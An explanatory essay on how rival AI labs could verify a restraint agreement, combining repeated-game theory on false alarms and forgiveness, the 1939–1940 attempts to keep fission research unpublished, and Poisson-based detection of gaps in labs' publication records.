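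Suppose that each lab independently has a 20% chance of a false alarm in any year. There is a 32% chance that exactly one lab sees an alarm and a 4% chance that both do. So in eight out of nine years with an alarm, only one lab sees it. If Birch sees a false alarm and stops complying, Alder knows only that it has kept its own promise and that Birch seems to have broken one. Alder then retaliates, and each lab believes that the other started it.

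*Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2006) proved that the problem remains even when the two sides' evidence nearly always agrees. In one example, a player sees a bad signal and starts to punish, as the grim trigger requires, but can't be sure that the other player saw it too. The punisher then sees a series of good signals. If good signals are more likely when the other player is still cooperating, each one makes the punisher more confident that the other player never saw the bad signal. Eventually the punisher would do better to cooperate again, so the grim trigger no longer works. When the private signals are varied enough, most rules that let an old signal affect behavior indefinitely fail in the same way.

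Rules based only on recent evidence survive. If each lab acts only on the last three years' signals, two labs that have seen nearly the same things will soon be back in step. But the threat of punishment is weaker, since Alder knows that Birch will forget a defection after three years. Mailath and Morris mention a result by Cole and Kocherlakota that in some versions of the game, limiting memory in this way drastically reduces what the players can achieve.

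The labs could also tell each other what they have seen. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012) proves that sufficiently patient players can restore cooperation by talking publicly, even if their messages do not directly affect their payoffs and nobody can check them. An official channel, such as the incident notification system that the United States and China have proposed, might serve this purpose. The proof requires, roughly, that each player's different actions lead to statistically different signals for the others. Secret work that leaves no trace does not meet this condition, because it gives the labs nothing to compare. A government may also withhold good evidence to protect an informant.

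### Forgiveness and what it costs

Because false alarms do so much harm, it seems sensible to forgive some apparent violations. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested this in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, where people played a repeated game in which chance sometimes changed their chosen move. When the payoffs made cooperation sustainable, the successful strategies did not retaliate against a first defection, and many of them returned to cooperation after punishing. FORRT's database of replications, in its entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists a successful repeat of the experiment by a later team. The players didn't know whether a hostile move was intended. Alder and Birch are in a worse position because they may not know whether there was a hostile move at all.

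For the labs, forgiveness could mean suspending cooperation for a while, as the cartel did, or waiting for a second signal. The next table keeps d at 0.9, the detection rate at 30% and the false alarm rate at 20%.

| Response to the signal | Value of the arrangement (V) | Largest resistible g |
|---|---|---|
| End the arrangement for ever | 3.6 | 0.32 |
| Suspend it for three years | 6.7 | 0.16 |
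| Suspend it for one year | 8.5 | 0.08 |
| End it only after signals in two consecutive years | 7.8 | 0.11 |

Every form of forgiveness makes the arrangement more valuable but also makes cheating more attractive. Under the two-signal rule, Alder could resist a temptation of 0.71 after one signal, because it is on its last chance. With a clean record it risks only a warning, so any temptation above 0.11 is enough to make it cheat.

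The labs can't avoid this trade-off by designing the punishment more cleverly. In all four rows, deterring another 0.1 of temptation lowers each lab's V by 2 points. Under a rule just strict enough to deter a temptation of g, each lab loses g × f/(q − f) a year to false alarms. That fraction depends only on the likelihood ratio, q/f. Here the ratio is 1.5, so the yearly loss is twice the temptation. If the labs could cut the false alarm rate to 2% without catching fewer defections, the ratio would be 15, and deterring another 0.1 would lower V by about 0.07 points instead of 2.

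They might improve the ratio by waiting before they punish. Escobar and Llanes (2015), in *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection*, studied players whose circumstances change in ways that others can't see. An apparently hostile act may only mean that a player's circumstances have changed, so the others forgive it, but they keep count of such acts and punish if the number becomes suspiciously high. A lab that hires security staff or cancels conference trips might deserve the same treatment.

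Counting signals is a slow way to detect cheating when each signal is weak. Suppose Birch watches Alder for 20 years and accuses it if the signal has appeared at least eight times. With the rates in the table, Birch would wrongly accuse an honest lab 3% of the time and catch a lab that cheated every year only 23% of the time. More indicators would speed this up if they didn't all have the same innocent causes.

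Even so, reviewing evidence in batches can help. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) shows that shortening the delay before partners receive information helps them cooperate when they can observe each other perfectly, but makes cooperation harder when monitoring is imperfect and the partners are already patient. Partners who react to each week's evidence will often punish bad luck, whereas partners who review a year's evidence at once can save punishment for a total that would be very unlikely unless someone had cheated. Two governments that share an AI agreement might therefore do better with an annual review than with continuous monitoring, as long as a year's delay is safe.

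### Where the model does not fit AI

In AI, a year's delay may not be safe. The condition above assumes that the labs will still deal with each other on much the same terms after a defection, but one lab might make an advance so decisive that the other can no longer punish it.

Abraham and colleagues, at the research organization RAND, modeled two countries that choose every round whether to speed up their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. The game ends when AGI arrives, which may happen in any round. Suppose that being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 0, and that a country that speeds up alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%. If either country has sped up, both lose 5 when AGI arrives. In each round before then, each country gains 1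 if neither speeds up and 0 if both do, while a country that speeds up alone gains 2.

If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, lasting restraint is worth 14 more to each country than a lasting race, while a one-round head start is worth only 3.8, so both hold back. If the chance is 50%, restraint is worth 6 more and the head start is worth 11, so both race. The calculation also assumes that each country immediately sees what the other has done. In the labs' example, a 20% chance each year that a decisive advance will wipe out all later payoffs from cooperation has the same effect as lowering d from 0.9 to 0.72. Even with perfect detection, the largest temptation a lab can resist then falls from 9 to 2.6.

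Reciprocity is therefore likely to weaken as the parties come to believe such an advance is near, which is also when each would most want the other to hold back. In November 2026, one prominent group of forecasters expected AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027. If Alder and Birch share that expectation, they have few future rounds to protect.

Late detection has a similar effect. Suppose a secret project yields g every year until Birch discovers it. Alder can resist a g of up to 9 if Birch is certain to discover the project within a year, but only up to 1.4 if discovery is just as certain but takes five years.

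The model also makes breakdown equally bad for both sides, but a lab that is far ahead may have little to fear from a rival that starts racing again. Stafford and Trager found that this can ruin a deal in which the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race. As the gap widens, the laggard's threat to rejoin weakens and the leader has less reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the deal. Sharing technology can work where payments fail because it keeps the laggard close enough to be a credible competitor, but it requires the leader to keep helping the rival it most wants to stay ahead of.

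## The attempt to keep fission research unpublished, 1939–1940

In the spring of 1939 a few physicists tried to persuade laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark not to publish certain results about uranium. The plan collapsed within weeks because one laboratory would not join. A year later American physicists made a similar plan work in their own country. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs both attempts from the participants' letters and cables and from interviews.

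In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, can split uranium atoms. Each split, or fission, releases energy. If it also releases neutrons, they may split more atoms, which release more neutrons, and so on. Such a chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Nobody yet knew whether each fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction.

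It was already too late to hide fission itself. Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi announced the discovery at a small conference in Washington on January 26, 1939, and two American laboratories confirmed it two days later (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, *Nuclear Fission*, 1986). Physicists in Berkeley heard of it only from a newspaper and observed it themselves within a day. Detecting the neutrons that fission released was much harder, because experimenters had to distinguish those few from the many they had used to cause it. According to Weart, only two groups were then doing such an experiment, one at Columbia University in New York and the other in Paris.

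### A letter and a missing cable

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about nuclear explosives since 1933. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Britain's leading physicists found scientific secrecy alien. They also suspected Szilard of wanting money because he had patented his ideas, though the government kept the patent secret at his request. In January 1939 he approached Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, who answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi considered a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions.

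Around this time a secretary at Columbia opened a telegram by mistake. Hans Halban, a physicist in Paris, had sent it to a colleague who had just been there. As Szilard remembered it, the telegram said that the experiments of Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, were secret. Szilard took this to mean that Joliot was working on fission and, like many scientists before him, was keeping quiet until he was ready to publish. Szilard was right that Joliot's group was studying fission, but partly by luck, because Joliot began those experiments only after the colleague had left Paris. It is unclear what the telegram was about.

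On February 2 Szilard wrote to Joliot that if fission released more than one neutron, somebody might be able to build extremely dangerous bombs, and physicists might then need to stop publishing on the subject. He said that his colleagues had not decided anything yet, that he would send a cable if they did, and that his letter was only meant to explain the cable in advance. Fermi also wrote to Joliot two days later, but did not mention secrecy. He said he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, and asked for help for another Italian refugee.

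Weeks passed without a cable. Joliot's colleague Lew Kowarski recalled that the group assumed the Americans had dropped the idea. "We simply published," he said. Their note appeared in *Nature* in mid-March and reported that fission releases neutrons, though not how many.

The French had drawn a reasonable but wrong conclusion from Szilard's silence. He had sent no cable because Columbia had not yet agreed on anything. By mid-March Fermi, Szilard and others there had also found the neutrons. They estimated about two per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They finished their papers on March 15, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, the next day. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi regarded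 publication as basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. Szilard was about to send his cable when he learned that the French had published.

Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that the number of neutrons was still unpublished, and that Joliot would have to stop publishing too if Columbia stayed silent, because Columbia could read his results and he could not read Columbia's. Szilard was relying on reciprocity, with anyone who published being shut out of everyone else's work. But that penalty could sway Joliot only if he knew Columbia had results worth reading, and he had not seen any. Fermi was unconvinced, and the two men took the question to George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the group, but he put off his decision.

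### What each side could see

While Pegram deliberated, Szilard and his friends looked for partners. On March 31 Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee, sent his close friend Halban a telegram that he and Szilard had written. They reported that physicists had already submitted papers on neutron emission to the *Physical Review* and had agreed to delay them, and they asked whether Joliot would do the same. Under their plan, authors would still send papers to journals to record the date of each discovery, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that no harm would follow. Meanwhile, participating laboratories would exchange the manuscripts privately.

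The plan gained support quickly. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised to help, and the organizers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Bohr doubted that anyone could make a fission bomb or keep important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to check with him before publishing. Richard Roberts's group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined.

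The French saw very little of this.

| What had happened | What the French could see |
|---|---|
| Fermi had agreed, reluctantly, to hold back Columbia's papers | Fermi's own letter, which did not mention secrecy, and later Weisskopf's assurance that the authors had agreed to wait |
| Leading physicists in America, Britain and Denmark had offered support | A proposal from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia's scientific community |
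| Roberts's group had found a harmless side effect of fission and had promised to withhold future papers | A news release that wrongly credited the group with the French discovery |

The news release came from Science Service, an American agency that supplied science stories to the press. In February it had reported that Roberts's group had seen neutrons from uranium. These were delayed neutrons, which radioactive fragments give off in the seconds after a fission, and which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. But on March 16, Science Service summarized the French note in *Nature* as a confirmation of what the Carnegie group had already announced. Weart thinks it very likely that the French saw this release. If so, they read that Americans had made the discovery first and given it to the newspapers, while other Americans were asking them not to publish.

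Around April 5 the French cabled Weisskopf that his proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because Science Service had told the American press about Roberts's work in February. They also complained that Szilard had never sent the cable he promised. Szilard replied that Roberts's paper was harmless, that Roberts's group had since promised to cooperate, and that the Americans were still holding back their papers. He asked whether the French would hold back theirs. The French replied the same day, saying that Joliot wanted to publish now.

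Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, gives a different reason. Joliot apparently refused because the *Physical Review* had printed a letter submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Smyth may have had the same work in mind, since Roberts's group also published its findings on delayed neutrons in that journal. Weart is the better source on the French side because he had the cables and Kowarski's recollections.

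The French physicists probably had other reasons besides the mistaken release, and they later recalled several. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. The group hoped to develop nuclear power, which they thought much closer than a bomb, and they would have found it harder to raise money if others had published first. They also doubted that anyone could circulate manuscripts in four countries without the Germans and the Soviets seeing them. Above all, they could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact. Weart suggests that they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

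The French could therefore refuse without suspecting anyone of cheating. They had no way to see that another laboratory was keeping the promise, and a laboratory that broke it would get the credit at once. The threat of losing future cooperation could not help much, because a single paper would reveal the secret permanently. Szilard's group might have done better to enclose Columbia's unpublished manuscripts with the proposal. That would have shown Joliot that the Americans had results and were withholding them, but it would also have given him those results before he had promised anything.

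### What the French paper set off

On April 7 the French sent *Nature* a paper estimating that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so their paper made a chain reaction look easier than it is. Pegram had meanwhile decided that secrecy was hopeless, not knowing how many people Szilard had won over, and Columbia asked the *Physical Review* to print its papers.

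*Nature* published the French estimate on April 22. Badash and colleagues describe what followed in Germany. Georg Joos, a physicist at Göttingen, wrote to the education ministry, which called a conference for April 29. The participants decided to secure all the uranium in the country. The chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office about the possibility of an explosive, and by the summer the army had set up its own office for nuclear research. In Britain, George Thomson of Imperial College alerted the government, and on April 26 a minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain as much Belgian uranium as they could. The French paper may also have encouraged Soviet physicists to approach their Academy of Sciences.

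Weart writes that the plan came "within an inch of success", but even if Joliot had agreed, the secrecy might not have lasted long. Counting the neutrons was difficult and few laboratories were equipped to do it, which favored secrecy. But fission was the most exciting subject in physics, newspapers were already writing about chain reactions, and German physicists were not part of the plan. Somebody in Berlin or Hamburg would probably have made the measurement before long. Success in 1939 might have delayed publication by months, which could have mattered with a war about to begin.

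### Why the American plan of 1940 worked

When the war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission and anything else with a possible military use. Scientists in the United States and the Soviet Union, which were still neutral, kept publishing much as before. The US government had set up a uranium committee after Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about a possible bomb, but would not impose secrecy. At the committee's meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

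Szilard had already begun holding back papers, starting with his own. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper concluding that a working nuclear reactor was a strong possibility, and asked the journal to delay printing it. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student working with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper arguing that neutrons could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, which would itself undergo fission. Turner did not realize that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard asked him to delay the paper and implied that there was an official effort to withhold such work, although hardly any existed.

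Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, soon created one. He had joined a division of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and in the spring of 1940 he persuaded it to set up a committee on publications. Breit ran the subcommittee on uranium and wrote to ask the editors of scientific journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. According to Smyth, Breit usually circulated each doubtful paper to the other five members, including Pegram and Eugene Wigner, a friend of Szilard's, and told the editor their decision. They approved harmless papers but sent sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit.

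Within a few weeks, physicists were censoring American fission research themselves, without any law or government order. Smyth praised their "complete cooperation", but his account also suggests that the censorship succeeded partly because so many physicists went into war work that they eventually submitted almost no papers to the committee.

The dated manuscripts probably helped, especially with younger researchers, because they let a scientist keep quiet without losing credit for a discovery. Szilard had been worried enough about physicists who had not yet made a name for themselves that he proposed paying them extra for not publishing. But Weisskopf's telegram had offered the French the same protection in 1939 and they still refused, so other differences must have mattered more.

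Breit did not have to win over every laboratory. Nearly all important American physics papers went through Tate's office at the *Physical Review*, so a few editors could stop a paper whether or not its author saw the danger. The request also came from the National Academy, not from a refugee without a job. In 1939 physicists had also worried that foreigners would publish first, but by June 1940 the British, French and German scientists who might have done so had been silent for nine months.

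The war also changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". German troops were then pursuing what remained of the French army. Fermi still objected to withholding results, but he complied when Pegram asked him to. Because the plan depended on a world war to change minds, it is weak evidence that scientists could withhold results in peacetime, or that rival countries could do so together. The plan also restricted only publication. The research continued, and it became a bomb program after 1941.

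### The papers that escaped

On June 15, 1940, while Breit was still writing to editors, the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced a new element, neptunium. This was the first step in the process that Turner had predicted would lead to plutonium, so anyone who read the letter could learn that he was right about that step. McMillan and Abelson did not knowingly break a promise. They were studying elements heavier than uranium and did not see how their work related to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and their protests helped Breit win agreement for his committee.

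A second paper revealed more than its author intended. In the spring of 1940 Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, rather than the tons of uranium physicists had assumed. They told only the British government. But Peierls had already published the method behind the calculation in a Cambridge journal, after wondering whether he should. In *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, explains that the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton read this paper and used it for their own calculation. By 1941 they had arrived at ten kilograms, so withholding the answer had not kept it from people who had the method and knew what to calculate.

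The most valuable result the physicists withheld was probably a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium, and carbon would work only if it absorbed hardly any of them. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that it met this condition. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram, who had changed his mind about secrecy since 1939, asked him to comply.

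German scientists measured the same quantity later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They abandoned carbon for heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks the course of the war might "conceivably" have been different if Fermi had published. He is right to be cautious, because although Fermi's figure would have corrected a serious mistake, the German project had other difficulties, and a working reactor is still far from a bomb.

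Withholding the figure also had a drawback for the Allies. The French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 were, like the Germans, committed to heavy water, and the British followed them in regarding carbon as a poor choice. Soviet scientists at first gave carbon little thought. Publication lets scientists correct one another's errors, and while the figure stayed unpublished, Germany's enemies shared its mistaken view of carbon.

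### Flyorov and the missing papers

Breit's committee kept papers out of the journals, and in 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) noticed that they were missing. In 1940 he and a colleague had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. Soviet nuclear research stopped after Germany invaded in June 1941, and Flyorov joined the armed forces, but he kept urging his colleagues to resume the research. He looked through foreign journals and found nothing new on the subject. In a 1995 review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* for The New York Review of Books, Peierls wrote that Flyorov "concluded, rightly," that the Americans had a secret project. Flyorov wrote to Stalin in April 1942.

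Stalin signed the order to investigate a uranium bomb on September 28, more than five months after Flyorov's letter, and historians doubt that the letter was the main cause. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's profile, *Georgy Flerov*, says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Peierls was unsure whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Even so, the story often ends with Stalin taking Flyorov's advice. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), a popular sketch, says he set up a bomb program "promptly".

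Soviet spies had already supplied much better evidence. In July 1941 a committee of British scientists reported that a bomb was possible, and the British government decided to build one. According to a summary of Holloway's book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), a spy in London confirmed this decision in September 1941, while Holloway said in his interview that the report reached Moscow in October. Either way, Moscow had the news at least five months before Flyorov wrote.

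Moscow did nothing with the report for almost a year. German troops were advancing on the city, and a weapon that might be ready in two or three years was not urgent. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, also distrusted the report because the British spies were sending such good material. According to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*, he thought the British might be trying to lure the Soviet Union into a costly scientific dead end. Later reports eased his doubts, and Stalin separately received information about German work on a bomb.

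Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* credits the intelligence reports with awakening the Kremlin's interest. In its introduction to a letter from Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, says that both Stalin's scientists and his spies prodded him to act. Flyorov may have had some influence indirectly. He also wrote to Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science in the wartime government, and in September 1942 Kaftanov and the physicist Abram Ioffe proposed that the work resume. Ioffe drafted the order that Stalin signed, but the project stayed small until after Hiroshima.

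The spies' stolen reports could contain the reasoning and the quantities, but somebody might have forged them. Flyorov's evidence, the gap in the journals, contained no details but would have been hard to fake, because hundreds of scientists would have had to stop publishing. Together the two were stronger than either alone, but hardly anybody could combine them. When officials consulted scientists in 1942 about resuming research, they did not mention the intelligence. Kurchatov read the British report only that autumn, after Stalin had signed the order, and judged at once that very good physicists had written it.

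### How little the gap revealed

Flyorov was right about America, but he would have seen much the same evidence if he had been wrong. American physicists began withholding their papers in the summer of 1940, when the government had spent only a few thousand dollars on uranium. Smyth's figures show that the first contract under the new arrangements, for $40,000, took effect that November. A year later the government had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000, compared with several million dollars for a single radar laboratory. It did not decide to enlarge the uranium work until December 1941. If Flyorov had searched the journals in early 1941 and concluded that the Americans were working hard on a bomb, he would have been wrong.

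The same method would have misled an American reading Soviet journals in early 1942 even more. He would have found little new on fission and might have inferred a secret Soviet project, but there was almost no Soviet research to hide, because the physicists had gone to the army or to other war work. Kurchatov himself had been protecting ships from mines.

Flyorov had one good reason to prefer his explanation. The American papers had stopped about eighteen months before the United States entered the war, while most of its physicists were still at their usual work. Military secrecy was the most likely cause of a sudden silence in a neutral country with many active researchers. This supports the conclusion that Americans were withholding fission research because they thought it might have a military use, but it doesn't show how much research they were doing or how close they were to a bomb.

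### The German project that was feared and not found

Many Allied scientists feared that Germany was ahead of them in building a bomb, and they had good reasons to believe that a German project existed. Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission in Berlin. In June 1939 Siegfried Flügge, another Berlin physicist, published a review showing that a large enough mass of uranium would explode, releasing its energy in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. By April 1940 the Americans had heard that the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin had set aside a large section for uranium research. They were right to take this seriously. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* quotes the physicist Werner Heisenberg's recollection that the authorities had assigned nuclear physicists to the problem as early as September 1939.

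The mistake was to infer from the existence of a German project that Germany was ahead. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb program, sent the Alsos Mission into Europe to find out how far the Germans had got, and it found that they were well behind. Holloway mentions an estimate that the whole German project employed about 1,000 people, including support staff. In 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg what he would need to build a bomb, and Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the physicists were not serious.

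Historians still disagree about why. Some argue that Heisenberg understood how little uranium a bomb required and hid this from his government. Others think he never worked it out, perhaps because he was not eager to build the weapon. He and other captured German scientists heard the news of Hiroshima in an English country house that the British had bugged, and he at first refused to believe that the bomb was atomic.

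During the war, Allied scientists could not tell from the journals how large the German fission project was. German physicists had stopped publishing on fission in September 1939, but so had the British and the French, as part of a general silence on military subjects. A German project of 1,000 people and one of 100,000 would both have kept their papers out of the journals, so the silence gave a likelihood ratio close to 1 between them. The fear of a German lead came from what people already believed about German science and intentions, and the silence did nothing to correct it.

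By the middle of the war, Germany had in effect decided not to build a bomb, but its enemies could not see that decision, so it gave them no reason to slow down. This shows how secrecy can keep a race going after one side has dropped out. Guarding against a German bomb was still sensible, because being caught without a bomb could have been far worse than running an unnecessary program.

To tell a large project from a small one, the Allies needed evidence that only a large one would produce. By 1951 the Soviet program employed more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining and construction. A project near that size leaves more evidence than a few missing papers.

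According to the Linda Hall Library, Flyorov told Stalin in 1942 that the Germans, as well as the British and Americans, must be working on a bomb, since none of them were publishing. In 1945 he traveled to Germany with the Soviet counterpart of the Alsos Mission and discovered that the German project had not advanced very far.

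## Gaps in the publication record

Georgy Flyorov noticed from his own reading that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, but an analyst with a database can be more exact. The analyst works out how many papers usually come from a group or named researcher, or appear on a topic, then watches for a drop and asks what could have caused it. Counting papers detects change fairly well but is a poor way to identify what changed.

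### Measuring a drop

Suppose Alder has averaged 10 papers a quarter on cheaper ways to train models, and this quarter it publishes 2. If papers appear independently of one another at a steady average rate, the number in a quarter follows the Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly k papers is λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!, where λ is the average. With an average of 10, the chances of 0, 1 and 2 papers are 0.005%, 0.05% and 0.23%, so the chance of 2 or fewer is about 0.3%, or one quarter in every 90 years. Birch can be fairly sure that the drop isn't just chance.

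Birch should be a little less sure than the Poisson formula implies, because papers do not appear independently. Researchers write for the same conference deadlines, and one large project can produce five papers in a week. If this bunching triples the variance of Alder's quarterly total (a measure of its spread around the average) compared with the Poisson formula, the chance of 2 or fewer papers is 4.5% under the negative binomial distribution, a common model for bunched counts. Birch can guard against this by comparing each quarter with the same quarter in earlier years. Birch also needs a long enough record. If it had only the previous quarter's 10 papers for comparison, the chance of such an uneven split between two ordinary quarters would be 1.9%.

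Birch will also be watching more than one topic. If it follows 50 across several labs, it makes 200 comparisons a year. Even if each comparison has only a 0.3% chance of a false alarm, there is a 43% chance of at least one during the year. At 4.5%, Birch should expect about nine. Most of these would be harmless if Birch used them only to decide where to look next, but no agreement would last long if it treated each one as a broken promise.

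A lab that hides only part of its research is much harder to catch. In the next table, Birch raises an alarm after a quarter with 2 or fewer papers or after a year with 23 or fewer. Each rule has a false alarm rate of about 0.3%, assuming the number of papers follows a Poisson distribution.

| Share of the topic's papers that Alder withholds | Chance of an alarm in one quarter | Chance of an alarm over a year |
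|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 3% | 20% |
| 50% | 12% | 79% |
| 80% | 68% | Over 99% |

Birch is much more likely to detect a change if it waits for a full year's papers, but it then learns of the change a year late. Even a year's count will usually miss a lab that withholds less than a third of its work on a topic. A lab with several hundred researchers could move ten of them to a secret project, and the drop in papers would be too small for any count to reveal.

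### Finding the cause

A real drop can have many causes. Alder may have assigned the team to a product launch, or its most productive author may have left. The researchers may have finished with the topic, or started calling it something else. They may now write blog posts instead of papers, or legal review may be taking longer. Alder may also be withholding a valuable or dangerous finding.

Birch can narrow down the cause by also counting papers on other topics and from other labs. If Alder published less on every topic, the likely cause is a company-wide policy or a shortage of time. If every lab published less on this topic, researchers may have lost interest in it, or it may have become so profitable that the labs all stopped sharing. The most suspicious pattern is that Alder publishes less on this topic alone, while other labs keep publishing on it and Alder's authors still work there.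 Even then, Birch can't tell restraint from commercial secrecy.

How Birch should interpret a drop in Alder's papers also depends on what Alder promised. If Alder promised to share its results, a drop suggests a breach. If it promised to hold back dangerous results, a drop in papers on a dangerous topic is what Birch would hope to see. If it promised to stop the research, the papers should stop whether it complied or continued in secret, so the drop has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Paper counts are therefore least useful for this last promise, which is also the hardest to check in other ways.

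### Missing papers as a sign of weapons research

Intelligence analysts have long faced the same problem with weapons programs. *Good Bugs, Bad Bugs* (Moodie, Loeb and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Defense University, proposes eight indicators of covert biological weapons research, one of which is a small number of publications compared with the number of scientists. Scientists generally need to publish to win recognition, so a government laboratory that employs many of them but publishes little may be stopping them from publishing. The analyst compares the laboratory's output with that of the country's universities rather than with its own past output, so this version of the method can work on a laboratory that has never published anything.

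"Publishing Is Visible, Withholding Is Not" gives the example of a March 1990 US Defense Intelligence Agency memo about Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research center. The center was buying materials for growing cells and for genetic engineering, and was acquiring a centrifuge suitable for viruses, but it had published nothing in these fields. According to the memo, analysts therefore "speculated" that the center was connected with biological weapons.

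Nobody would expect a nuclear research center to publish on viruses, so its lack of papers on the subject meant nothing until the analysts learned from its purchases that it was equipping itself for such research. The missing papers then counted against one innocent explanation, that the center had opened an ordinary civilian biology program, though such a program might also have been too new to have results. An AI analyst could reason in the same way about a company that buys many chips and hires many researchers but publishes nothing.

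Iraq was developing biological weapons at the time, but this doesn't establish that Tuwaitha was involved or that the method is reliable. Moodie and colleagues picked the example knowing that Iraq had a program. They did not apply their indicators to a list of countries and count how often a shortage of papers pointed to an innocent laboratory, so their work provides neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. Nearly every country had some biotechnology, which created a great deal of "noise", and they expected the indicators, taken together, to show where to look more closely, not to provide conclusive proof.

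They also treated some published papers as warning signs, such as research on how to make a vaccine ineffective or a germ more contagious. If publishing such research makes a country more suspect, then not publishing it must make the country at least slightly less suspect, because the two possible results must average out to the analyst's original estimate. Gaps in publication and alarming papers can both be warning signs only if a third result is reassuring. Here that would be a laboratory that publishes about as much as its staff could be expected to produce, on subjects that raise no alarm.

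Published papers can expose a breach more directly than missing ones can. The International Atomic Energy Agency reads the scientific literature to help check that countries have declared their nuclear material. In 2004 it found publications by Egyptian nuclear scientists that pointed to experiments Egypt had not reported, and it opened an investigation. The scientists had apparently seen no reason to hide the experiments. Analysts can hope for similar carelessness from AI researchers when a government has promised to stop some research but has not told every laboratory, though not when a project is deliberately hidden.

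### How little AI companies publish

Birch can notice a drop only if a lab publishes regularly, and most AI companies do not. In July 2026 a Stanford team that included John Ioannidis, who studies how science is done, posted a preprint on the publications of 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at $1 billion or more. According to *全球317家AI独角兽调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese site NetEase (网易), the team looked for papers from 1998 to 2025 and found that more than half of the companies had none that qualified. Ioannidis called it a strange paradox that a field said to be transforming science had produced almost no scientific literature.

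The companies led 18 papers in 2016 and 534 in 2025, and the number they collaborated on rose from 5 to 416. Their 950 papers in 2025 were about 0.1% of the more than 900,000 AI papers published worldwide that year. The companies' total grew by about 50% a year on average, partly because there were more companies. This growth complicates the choice of a baseline, because a lab that publishes as much as it did last year may be withholding a larger share of its results.

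Spread evenly, 950 papers would be three per company per year. A company with that average has a 47% chance of publishing nothing in a given quarter, so an empty quarter would not be evidence of withholding. For an empty quarter to be a 1-in-100 event, the company would have to average about five papers a quarter on the topic Birch cares about. Few companies come close, because output is very uneven. The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received almost 40%.

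A company's past papers are a better guide than its size to how much it can be expected to publish. The Stanford team found no significant correlation between a company's valuation and the number of papers it published, and only a weak positive correlation between the money it had raised and whether it had published anything. Comparing publications with resources, as the analysts did with Tuwaitha, is much less informative for AI companies because it is not unusual for a rich company with many researchers to have no papers.

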